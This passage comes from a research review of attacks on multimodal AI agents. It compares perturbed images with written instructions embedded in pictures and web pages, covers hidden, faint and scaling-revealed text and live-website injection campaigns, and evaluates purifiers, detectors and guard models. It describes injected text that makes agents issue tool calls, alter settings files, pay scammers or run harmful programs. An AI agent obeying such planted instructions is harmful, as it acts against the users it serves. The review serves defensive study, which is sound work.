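| Anthropic's software, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates on the three sites with pop-ups. That may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of those defences, because the two kinds of agent faced different malicious tasks and the Browser-Use agents could read the instruction in the page's code as well as on the screen.

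Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked it to summarise them. Sending a message is a normal part of replying, so the planted instruction fitted in with what the agent was already doing. An attacker who posts one instruction for everyone can't match it to each visitor's request, but can post it where most visitors will have similar requests. The seller of a perturbed product photo benefits in the same way, because nearly every agent that sees the photo is shopping.

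### Words inside pictures

A product photo can contain either legible words or a perturbation, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, compared the two on the same tasks. They used 77 of the attacker's goals from the *VisualWebArena* tests by Wu and colleagues, such as making an agent report a false price or add an item to the basket. For the perturbed pictures they used the method developed by Wu and colleagues, which prepares each picture on CLIP, an open model that matches images with text. In both cases, the attacker changed only the picture:

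| Model | Words in the picture | Perturbed picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 14% |

The scores for the perturbed images look fair, since Wu and colleagues had themselves measured 19% for GPT-4o when it wrote its own captions, as it did in this test.

The gap was widest when the attacker needed exact text. Written instructions made an agent give out a wrong email address in 65% of cases, while perturbed images never did. Li and colleagues argue that this type of perturbation can change a simple attribute, such as a product's apparent colour, but cannot convey an address. This limit applies to images prepared on a different model. With access to the target model's weights, Aichberger and colleagues made it write whole programs without mistakes.

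Written instructions were less effective than perturbed images when the researchers inserted the attacker's goal into the page's text without rewording it. These attacks succeeded in only 2% to 10% of cases. The successful wording came from a language model that repeatedly revised the text based on the agent's responses.

### Tests on leading models in 2026

Perturbed images look much weaker in the most recent comparison, *Repeat-After-Me*. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of a document and an ordinary question about it, such as what a certain field contained. The attacker controlled only the picture. One goal was to make the model issue a tool call, a command that other software would execute, with exactly the right name and details. The other was to make it reveal private information that its instructions told it to protect. Each goal had 100 cases.

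The new attack adds one line of text to the picture. Instead of arguing for a different task, the text concentrates on the output that the attacker wants. A second model then rewrites the line after each failure, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. The table gives the success rates for tool calls:

| Model | New text, after rewriting | New text, first attempt | Text in the style of *VPI-Bench* | Best of three perturbation methods |
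|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 32% | 18% | 10% |

For private information, the rewritten text succeeded in at least 90% of cases on all three models, while the perturbed images never succeeded in more than 1%. One of the perturbation methods was again that of Wu and colleagues. The researchers built another, preparing each image on three open models together with no limit on how far the pixels could change. It failed in every case, so a tight limit on pixel changes does not explain the perturbations' low success rate.

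Chen and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the number of possible outputs. An image classifier with *K* categories has *K* possible answers. A language model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has

*N*ᴸ

possible outputs of length *L*. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a command 20 tokens long, this gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, only one of which is the attacker's command. An image that pushes a classifier roughly in the right direction may still produce the desired label, but a command with one wrong token may not run. Small differences between models can therefore ruin a perturbation prepared elsewhere. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. It can't be the whole story, because perturbations do produce exact commands when the attacker has the weights.

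Written instructions avoid much of this difficulty because developers train all these models to read text in pictures. The attacker only has to make the model treat the text as a command.

The comparison still gives written instructions two advantages. The text could be rewritten using up to 1,600 replies from the target model, while the perturbations had to work on a model they had never been tried on. Without rewriting, the text succeeded in only 4% and 6% of cases on the two most resistant models. The goals also required exact output, whereas perturbed photos have done better at changing what a product appears to be, as in the watch examples.

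The main test also did not involve a browser. The image was part of the user's message, whereas an agent's software may label a screenshot as tool output, which models learn to trust less. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker in that case but did not test this.

#### One text for many users and models

The rewritten text sometimes worked in new cases too. When the researchers moved text refined for one document and question to another document with a different question, it succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text refined on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the same two models in 20% and 39% of cases. These rates are well below the original 47% and 85%, but much higher than those of perturbed images on the same models and goal.

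A written attack can also keep working after its text is removed. In a simulated chat channel run by the agent software OpenClaw, the attacker tried to make the agent change a settings file that it reads every time it starts. Once the file has changed, the agent will follow the altered settings even if the attacker deletes the original message. A text message alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture containing text raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The researchers then repeated the attack on their own real OpenClaw installation, where the agent downloaded and ran a harmful program.

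### Text that people cannot easily see

An obvious pop-up works only if nobody is watching, so attackers have an incentive to hide their text, for example by putting it in the page's code but outside the visible area. An agent that reads the code may receive this text, but one that reads only screenshots won't.

Faint text in a picture can carry instructions to agents that read screenshots. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers hid instructions in a picture, in a colour that was hard for a person to distinguish from the background, and Comet treated them as commands. In Fellou, another AI browser, ordinary visible text on a page could override the user's request as soon as the user asked the browser to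 open that page. The researchers, who work for the rival browser company Brave, reported both problems to the developers before publishing. They give no success rates, so the report doesn't show how reliable the attacks were.

Some models follow written instructions so faint that a user would probably overlook them, while others follow only clear ones. When Chen and colleagues faded their text until it almost matched the background, the success rate fell from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

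Users may also not see written instructions in an image. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once software shrinks them. The instructions can appear because shrinking merges groups of pixels. Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model, often without showing the user the result.

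The security firm Trail of Bits made this work on the AI service Genspark and several Google products, including Gemini's website, Gemini's command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In the main demonstration, a user uploaded an image to the command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. This was possible because a connected service was set to act without asking the user for confirmation. The images also had to suit the way each product shrank them, because different programs merge pixels differently. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model will receive, and requiring confirmation for sensitive actions.

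Images with hidden text are easy to confuse with perturbed images because both can look like ordinary pictures. But a person could read the hidden instruction after shrinking the image or, if the text is faint, raising the contrast. A calculated perturbation usually contains no readable message, even when enlarged, because it works through the model's response to the pixel values. Shrinking, which reveals some hidden text, may also destroy a perturbation that the attacker has not designed to survive it.

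An attacker who hides text that appears when an image is shrunk also needs to know how the product resizes images, rather than the weights of its model. Several products may resize images the same way while using different models.

### What has turned up on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that used written instructions to target AI agents. The first used a website that imitated the documentation for a programming tool. In hidden text, the attackers told agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site accepted payment by card or cryptocurrency. The second used a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website, where the attackers hid text telling AI systems that the copy was the official site. The attackers also filled both sites with search terms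 so that agents would be more likely to find them.

Zscaler tested the first site on its own agent, using 26 models and no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the second site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the copy as genuine in one test condition, but no model did when it also had the official site for comparison. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a test in which the company supplied the agent and removed its spending limits.

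There is no confirmed victim either. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment could have come from a person.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported similar attempts in March 2026, in a collection of written injections from live websites. The most common method, at 37.8%, was plain visible text, and most of the rest hid the text in the page's code or styling. Some injections were pranks or protests, including an instruction to print "cabbage" five million times. Others were meant to make agents delete data, send money or buy running shoes. A page selling military-style glasses contained 24 attempts to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it, but Unit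 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a reviewer in use. A fake running blog appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's, so the two reports partly cover the same activity.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The researchers looked for known patterns of injection text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious instructions, but few advanced attacks. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes them suggesting that attackers had not yet adopted published research methods on a large scale.

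The security company Forcepoint reported ten more written injections in the same week. A Forcepoint researcher points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the damage depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that only summarises pages poses little risk.

None of these reports documents a calculated perturbation used against a deployed agent. The closest case in Unit 42's collection is the page for military-style glasses, which displayed some of its text as an image, but the image still showed written words. The ChatGPT Atlas demonstration isn't an example either, because the researchers gave the browser the altered picture themselves.

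The lack of reported attacks with perturbed images is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Google searched the text of web pages and left social media for a later study, so it could not have detected a perturbed photo. Victims might not report an attack either, because a diverted purchase can look like an ordinary bad choice.

Attacks using perturbed images are probably still rare, partly for practical reasons. Anyone who can edit a web page can add a sentence to it, and the same sentence may work on agents from several companies. A perturbed image takes more preparation and usually works on fewer models. It makes most sense for someone who wants to influence an agent's choice without leaving suspicious text, such as a dishonest seller whose customers use agents built on a known open model.

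### The two attacks side by side

| | Perturbed image | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Usually the weights of the agent's model or a close relative, plus the ability to post a picture | The ability to post text or a picture. The highest rates on leading models also took up to 1,600 trial attempts per case (Chen and colleagues) |
| **Visibility** | Often looks like an ordinary photo, though changes may show on plain backgrounds | Ranges from obvious pop-ups to faint text, text in the page's code and text that appears only after shrinking |
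| **Reach across requests** | High in shopping tests on open models, where the altered item suited the request | Varies widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when replying to emails and 17% when summarising them (Cao and colleagues) |
| **Reach across models** | Good among close relatives. For exact tool calls, 0–10% on three leading commercial models, but some success at changing product choices | Broader. Text refined on Claude Opus 4.7 produced exact tool calls in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Chen and colleagues) |
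| **Evidence of real use** | None in the reports by Unit 42, Google, Forcepoint or Zscaler, which mainly looked for text | Found on live websites in all four reports, with no confirmed victim of the payment scam that Zscaler investigated |

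## Does cleaning images before the agent reads them help?

Cleaning can stop many perturbed images, but it makes agents less accurate on ordinary pages and is much less effective against attackers who prepare for it. In the most thorough test on shop pages, published in November 2026, an agent with a purifier chose the right product on 85.0% of attacked pages and lost 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on harmless ones. When the attacker knew about the purifier, accuracy under attack fell to 57.5%.

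Cleaning images before the agent reads them, called input purification, works with any model and doesn't require the developer to retrain it or know which images are malicious. It is unlikely to help much against instructions written in the image. If a cleaned image is clear enough for the agent to read a price, the agent can probably read an instruction in it too.

### What each method does to a picture

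JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. Blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. If an attacker changes three neighbouring values of 120 to 128, 112 and 128, their plain average is about 123, which is close to the original. Blurring also softens the edges of small letters.

Added noise changes every value by a random amount. The perturbation is still there, but random changes of similar size can drown it out.

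Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to the nearest permitted level, which can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. With three bits per value instead of eight, there are 8 levels instead of 256, spaced about 36 steps apart. A value of 120 becomes 109. If the attacker has raised it to 125, it still becomes 109 and the change disappears. If the attacker has raised it to 136, it becomes 146, so a change of 16 steps grows to 37.

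Diffusion purification uses a generative model that has learned to turn random noise into natural-looking pictures. The purifier first mixes noise into the picture:

*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) · *x* + √(1 − α(*t*)) · *n*

Here *x* is the picture, *n* is random noise and *t* is the noise level, from 0 to 1. As *t* rises, α(*t*) falls from 1 towards 0. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes as the standard purifier of this type, has a published setting of *t* = 0.075. On a common noise schedule, this gives the picture a weight of 0.97 and the noise a weight of 0.25. The generative model then removes the noise in steps, filling in what a natural picture would probably contain. For example, a watch keeps its outline, but the model may redraw the small print on its face incorrectly.

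Scrambling the attacker's pattern can be enough, even if cleaning doesn't recover the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly smooth it into something less harmful. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), which concerns pictures altered to disrupt image generators, found that heavy JPEG compression turned carefully calculated changes into something close to random error.

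Diffusion purifiers also change harmless pictures more than simple filters do, so researchers need two measurements to judge a defence:

clean cost = accuracy on harmless pages without the defence − accuracy with it

robust accuracy = share of attacked pages on which the agent still gives the right answer

Attack success alone can be a misleading measure of a filter, because a filter can lower it by making the agent useless. If a filter ruined every photo in a shop with five products, the agent would choose at random and the attacker would succeed only one time in five.

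### How well did simple filters work?

Han and colleagues cleaned every product picture on the page, including the harmless ones, before their agents saw it. The attacker had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and had not prepared for the cleaning:

| Cleaning | Harmless tasks done correctly | Clicks on the attacker's item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
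| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Only the strongest noise cut the attack's success by half, and it made the agent fail about two in five ordinary tasks. Attack success may have dropped partly because the agent could no longer recognise the products. Blur didn't hurt performance on ordinary tasks, but it stopped only about one attack in ten.

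Because the tests included only tasks the agent had already completed, ordinary variation between runs could look like harm from cleaning. But blurring the images did not lower accuracy, so variation probably explains little of the ten-point losses from JPEG compression and mild noise.

The same filters worked much better in Seip and Hein's tests, where the attacker had a budget of 8/255. JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, about the rate for an unaltered photo. Blur about as strong as in the WebMirage tests left an average success rate of 25% across the four models, and blur half as strong left 65%. Random noise with a typical size of 4/255 left 39%, and noise of 8/255 left 23%. Seip and Hein didn't measure how much the filters reduce an agent's performance when there is no attack, but they warn that strong filters could make text harder for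 an agent to read.

*MissClick* (2026) found a similar effect in models that locate an item on the screen and return its coordinates. Without a filter, perturbed images made two models point to the wrong place in 75% and 73% of cases. JPEG compression or mild blur reduced these rates to below 21% and 17%. The filters also reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at one particular place to below 5%. On unperturbed images, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one point for one model and five points for the other.

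The results vary so much partly because attackers prepare their images differently. Lin and colleagues tested the JPEG and blur settings used by Seip and Hein on two attacks, using the same shop pages. The agent chose correctly on 95.0% to 96.7% of pages against Seip and Hein's attack, which had a budget of 8/255, but on only 28.3% to 31.7% against images with a budget of 64/255 that were prepared to withstand ordinary web processing. A filter that removes a subtle, fragile perturbation may therefore do little against a larger one designed to survive processing.

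An attacker can also prepare for a particular filter. When Seip and Hein prepared their attack for JPEG compression, its success rate rose most on Qwen3-VL, from 21.6% to 53.3%. *DRIFT* (2026) found the same pattern in models that control robots. Stronger JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate to 2%, but preparing for the compression brought it back up to 28.7%. In both studies, the attack was still weaker with JPEG compression than without a filter.

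### What happens when the purifier shrinks the page?

Before November 2026, published tests of image cleaning for agents covered simple filters but not diffusion purifiers. Lin and colleagues tested several diffusion purifiers on their five-product shop pages, and also had the agent answer questions about text in photographs.

Many purifiers come from research on image classifiers and shrink every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their generative model expects. A classifier can often recognise a dog at that size, but shrinking the shop pages from 960 by 540 pixels discards about seven eighths of the pixels and makes small text unreadable.

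The researchers ran one purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, in two ways. The first shrank the picture. The second kept the original resolution by cutting the picture into overlapping tiles, cleaning each tile and joining them again. The table gives the clean cost in percentage points:

| Task and model | Shrunk | Original resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about text, Qwen3-VL | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| Same task, 1,000 new questions | 41.5 | 5.9 |
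| Questions about text, Qwen2.5-VL | 58.8 | 26.5 |
| Shop pages, Qwen3-VL | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| Shop pages, Qwen2.5-VL | 22.5 | 2.5 |

Keeping the original resolution helped in every case, but Qwen2.5-VL still lost about 26 points on questions about text. Developers therefore can't assume a purifier that suits one model will suit another.

The 4.0-point loss also depends on repetition. Lin and colleagues made 20 cleaned copies of each photograph and took the most common answer. A purifier adds different random noise each time, so the copies differ slightly and sometimes lead to different answers. With a single copy, the loss averaged 10.8 points.

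On shop pages, almost all the damage from cleaning came from changes to the product photos. Cleaning only the photos lowered the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages about as much as cleaning the whole page did. When the researchers blanked out the photo of the product the user wanted, accuracy fell to 21%, about what the agent would get by guessing. The agent needs the same photos that the attacker alters, so leaving the rest of the page alone avoids almost none of the loss.

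### How much protection did the purifier give on shop pages?

The attacker in the main test knew the agent's model but not the defence, and used the 64/255 images prepared to withstand web processing. For a fair comparison, Lin and colleagues chose settings for the simple filters that cost no more accuracy on harmless pages than Divide-and-Conquer did. The table also includes some stronger settings and other purifiers:

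| Method | Clean cost (points) | Right choice under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| Three-bit colour | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| Random noise, typical size 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| Two-bit colour | 10.0 | 35.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 85.0% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 83.3% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.4 | 15.5 | 83.3% |
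| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% |

Divide-and-Conquer led the matched filters by 45 points. The test used only 60 attacked pages, so the 95% confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 31 to 56 points, but Divide-and-Conquer also led in two further tests. On 273 new pages with different kinds of product, and against a wider set of images, the agent chose correctly 83.2% of the time with the purifier and at most 44.0% with the matched filters. On Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3%.

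More noise helps only up to a point. Raising the fixed noise level from 0.2 to 0.4 gave no extra protection and nearly quadrupled the performance loss on clean images, because the generative model had to fill in more of the picture.

Some purifiers try to avoid this by adding only as much noise as each image seems to need. SSNI, which estimates that level for each image, was 18 points less robust on these pages than a fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean inputs by the same amount. Its estimate for a perturbed photo was almost the same as for the clean version, so it added too little noise. Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise to the parts of the page that the agent's model responds to most strongly, but removing this feature made no clear difference.

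### A worked example with 200 pages

Suppose an agent visits 100 harmless shop pages and 100 attacked ones. Without cleaning, the agent in this study was right on 93% of harmless pages. The attack succeeded on about 62% of attacked pages, so the agent can have been right on at most 38%. Applying the measured rates gives these expected numbers of correct choices:

| | No cleaning | Heavy JPEG (quality 10) | Divide-and-Conquer |
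|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless pages | 93 | 85.5 | 90 |
| 100 attacked pages | 38.3 at most | 68.3 | 85 |
| All 200 pages | 131.3 at most | 153.8 | 175 |

The purifier beats heavy JPEG on both kinds of page, so heavy JPEG's main advantage is speed. Whether either is better than no cleaning depends on how common attacks are:

break-even share of attacked pages = clean cost / (clean cost + accuracy gained under attack)

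The purifier breaks even when about 6% of pages are attacked (3.0 / (3.0 + 46.7)), and heavy JPEG breaks even at 20% (7.5 / (7.5 + 30.0)). Below these thresholds, cleaning would cause more wrong choices than it prevented. Both thresholds would be lower if the undefended agent was right on fewer than 38.3% of attacked pages. The purifier's 3.0-point loss of accuracy on clean pages is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 6.5 points, and the loss on new pages was only 1.0 point.

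Probably far fewer than one page in twenty has a perturbed image, so by this count an agent that cleaned the images on every page would do slightly worse overall. But this count weights all mistakes equally. A developer might accept several slightly worse rugs to prevent one purchase from a dishonest seller, especially if the agent can spend large sums.

### What if the attacker knows about the purifier?

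Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and let them prepare a new image for each page. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger setting | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
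| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Random noise, typical size 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| SSNI | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

The starting figure for Divide-and-Conquer is 87.5% here instead of 85.0% because this test used the wider set of images. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Attackers who knew about the defence overcame most of the protection from JPEG and random noise. Divide-and-Conquer lost 30 points, so the agent would be right on about 57 of the 100 attacked pages in the example instead of 85. The stronger setting, which adds more noise to most of the page, held up much better, and the loss on clean pages rose only from 3.0 to 5.3 points. On this evidence, it's the best option for a developer who expects attackers to learn which purifier is in use.

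Those results could be too favourable, because a better attack might succeed more often. When the researchers continued the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level, but only from 97.5% to 95% with Divide-and-Conquer. However, 97.5% is far above the overall 57.5%, so the check is weak evidence about pages on which the purifier was already performing poorly. The researchers did not report this check for the stronger setting.

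Testing purifiers properly also takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. The purifier's random output complicates scoring, because a model may sometimes misread a cleaned picture that it would otherwise have recognised. Even so, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that other researchers have broken diffusion purifiers for image classifiers.

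On the other hand, the attacker in the shop test knew the exact page, including the competing products and the position of every photo, which an ordinary seller would not. The test therefore doesn't show that one posted image could get past the purifier on many different pages. An attacker would have to allow for both changing layouts and the purifier's random noise, which is probably harder, but the study did not measure how much harder.

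### Why did DiffCAP do so much better in its own study?

DiffCAP did badly on the shop pages, although it had looked strong in the paper that introduced it, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It adds noise to the picture in small steps. After each step, an image encoder summarises the picture as a list of numbers, and DiffCAP compares this list with the previous one. When their similarity reaches a threshold, normally 0.96 out of 1, DiffCAP stops adding noise and the generative model rebuilds the picture.

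Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough noise will restore an attacked picture's original label. They also show that the expected change in the encoder's summary shrinks as the noise builds up. This supports using a stopping rule, but it doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will stop at the right moment for every picture.

Their tests used general questions and captions instead of agents. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about text in photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255:

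| Defence | Correct on harmless pictures | Correct on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG with trained settings | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP gave the best protection, but LLaVA lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers on harmless pictures when it was used. The loss was much smaller on captions and general questions, and DiffCAP slightly improved some captions.

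The shop pages were a harder test because their perturbations were up to 16 times larger, and some were broad, smooth patterns instead of fine grain. DiffCAP probably stopped adding noise too early, since purifiers with a higher fixed noise level did much better on the same pages. Errors in reimplementing DiffCAP are unlikely to explain the gap, because Lin and colleagues closely reproduced its published results on two of the original image collections. Perturbation size doesn't fully explain it either, because DiffCAP also did worse than Divide-and-Conquer on text photographs with a budget of 8/255, where the agent was right 60.6% of the time with DiffCAP and 87.6% with Divide-and-Conquer.

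The two studies also differ on how much attackers gain from knowing about the defence. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, they gained little. With DiffCAP, LLaVA answered 22.7% of the text questions correctly under an ordinary attack and 21.7% under the most effective attack designed to defeat DiffCAP. On the shop pages, attackers' knowledge of the defence cut accuracy from 25% to 10%. That test covered only 20 pages, but the drop suggests that the earlier attacks may have been too weak to show how far protection could fall.

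### A purifier trained on attacked images

DiffPure, Divide-and-Conquer and DiffCAP all use generative models trained without attacked images. *CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an image-editing model on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals, so that it learns what to remove. A separate language model also adds a protective phrase to the start of the user's question.

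The attacks were meant to make three older models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, give a false description of a picture. They succeeded in 74% to 100% of cases without a defence and in none with *CoDefend*. DiffPure also stopped all of them, so the extra training wasn't needed for that. The main benefit of the training was less damage to harmless pictures, whose captions became 4% to 6% less similar to the pictures with *CoDefend* and 10% to 17% less similar with DiffPure.

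The trained purifier also worked on attacks it had not seen in training, but adding the protective phrase sometimes made answers worse. Under one such attack, BLIP's question-answering accuracy was 59% with the purifier alone. Adding the phrase lowered it to 50%, the same as with no defence.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about *CoDefend*, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published attack of this kind as of June 2026. The 0% success rate therefore shows only that *CoDefend* stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test an agent that has to pick one product from a crowded page.

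### How long does cleaning take?

An agent may have to clean a new screenshot after every action, so even a short delay adds up. Seip and Hein ruled out diffusion purification partly because they expected it to be too slow. Lin and colleagues avoided much of this delay by cutting Divide-and-Conquer from 200 processing steps to four, with almost no change in accuracy. The Divide-and-Conquer results reported here come from this faster version.

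The researchers timed one cleaned copy of a shop page on powerful data-centre hardware. Because each purifier's accuracy depends on several copies, the last column multiplies that time by the number of copies:

| Purifier | One copy | Copies per page | Total, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 45.57 s | 4 | 182 s |
| SSNI | 12.35 s | 10 | 124 s |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 s | 8 | 4.6 s |
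| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 1.05 s | 4 | 4.2 s |

In their own tests with smaller pictures, Fu and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds per picture for DiffCAP and 2.3 seconds for DiffPure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that *CoDefend* causes a noticeable delay but give no times.

For a task with 15 screenshots, the faster Divide-and-Conquer would add about a minute. Photographs with text would take much longer, because each picture needs 20 copies at 1.41 seconds each, or 28 seconds in total. A company could shorten the wait by making the copies in parallel, but it would still pay for the computing, and the agent's model would have to read every copy. JPEG compression takes a small fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, so it may be a tempting default even though it protects much less.

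## Can filters catch the image, the page or the resulting action?

Existing filters catch many written injections but have a poor record against perturbed images. Unlike image cleaning, a filter leaves the picture unchanged and flags anything that looks suspicious. Developers can filter the image or page when the agent receives it, a model's written description of the image, or the agent's proposed action before the browser carries it out.

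Judging a filter takes two numbers:

hit rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

false-alarm rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

If a filter flags 15% of attacked pages and also 15% of harmless pages, a flagged page is no more likely to have been attacked than an unflagged one.

### Checking the image or page

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors on attacks against browsing agents. Half of the detectors read only text, and most of these look for instructions. PromptArmor, for example, has GPT-4o judge whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. It caught 96% of the texts from malicious pop-ups in *VPI-Bench*, but none of the hidden web-form texts that lacked explicit instructions. When the researchers reworded malicious forum posts to remove explicit instructions, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. A perturbed photo adds no text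 to the page, so a text detector can examine it only if another model first describes it in words.

The other detectors examine the picture or screenshot. The simplest method is to ask GPT-4o whether it contains an injected prompt. JailGuard makes several slightly altered copies of the picture, has a model describe each one, and raises an alarm if the descriptions differ too much. The idea is that small changes should disrupt a perturbation more than they disrupt an ordinary photo. But on the whole-page perturbations from *WebInject*, JailGuard flagged 5.4% of attacked screenshots and 5.0% of harmless ones.

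*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines two other signals. The first is how much the contrast between neighbouring pixels varies across the screenshot. An ordinary page mixes flat areas with sharp edges, so the variation is large, and the researchers found that attacked pages tended to be smoother. The second is wording that might prompt an action, such as a request to click a link or enter a password. SnapGuard extracts the words from both the original screenshot and a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint text.

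SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It took 1.8 seconds per image without a graphics processor, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table gives the share of items that each method flagged. The "any of five" column counts an alarm from any of the image detectors that Liu and colleagues combined:

| Item checked | GPT-4o | Any of five | SnapGuard |
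|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with a malicious forum post or issue report | 92.9% | 100% | 71% |
| Screenshot with a malicious pop-up | 75.5% | 84.7% | 70% |
| Screenshot with a whole-page perturbation | 0% | 12.8% | 53% |
| Perturbed product photo on its own | 3.0% | 28.9% | 75% |
| Screenshot containing a perturbed product photo | 0% | 12.0% | 13% |
| Harmless photo | 0% | 4.4% | 4% |
| Harmless screenshot | 0.3% | 16.8% | 14% |

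The five detectors together flagged harmless screenshots more often than perturbed ones. Adjusting thresholds would not have helped much, because the detectors with adjustable thresholds rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless item only 52% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

SnapGuard found a useful signal in whole-page perturbations and in product photos examined on their own. But when the photo was part of a page, SnapGuard's hit rate fell to 13%, just below its false-alarm rate for harmless screenshots. This is probably because a small photo barely changes a measurement taken across the whole screen.

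Training a detector on a particular attack helps it catch that attack but often not others. Liu and colleagues trained a text classifier on malicious forum posts, and it caught 90% of new posts of the same kind but none of the other attacks.

#### A guard trained on many written attacks

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this problem in *WARD* by using much more varied training data. They trained their guard model on 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. WARD reads the screenshot, the page's code and the user's request, so it can compare a suspicious passage with its surroundings. It runs while the agent chooses its next action and finishes first, so it adds no delay.

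Both versions of WARD caught every attack in four collections not used for training. The larger version wrongly flagged 0.25% of 7,605 steps in ordinary web tasks. The researchers also added text to pages to imitate the guard's own output and falsely declare the page harmless. This text cut the larger version's detection rate to as low as 17%, but the rate rose to 100% after they trained WARD on similar tricks.

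These results are for written attacks. WARD's malicious training examples were prompts in pop-ups, banners, emails, posts and similar places, and the four other collections also tested written injections. A perturbed photo contains none of the wording that WARD learned to recognise, so WARD's near-perfect scores are weak evidence that it would catch one.

### Checking the description of the image

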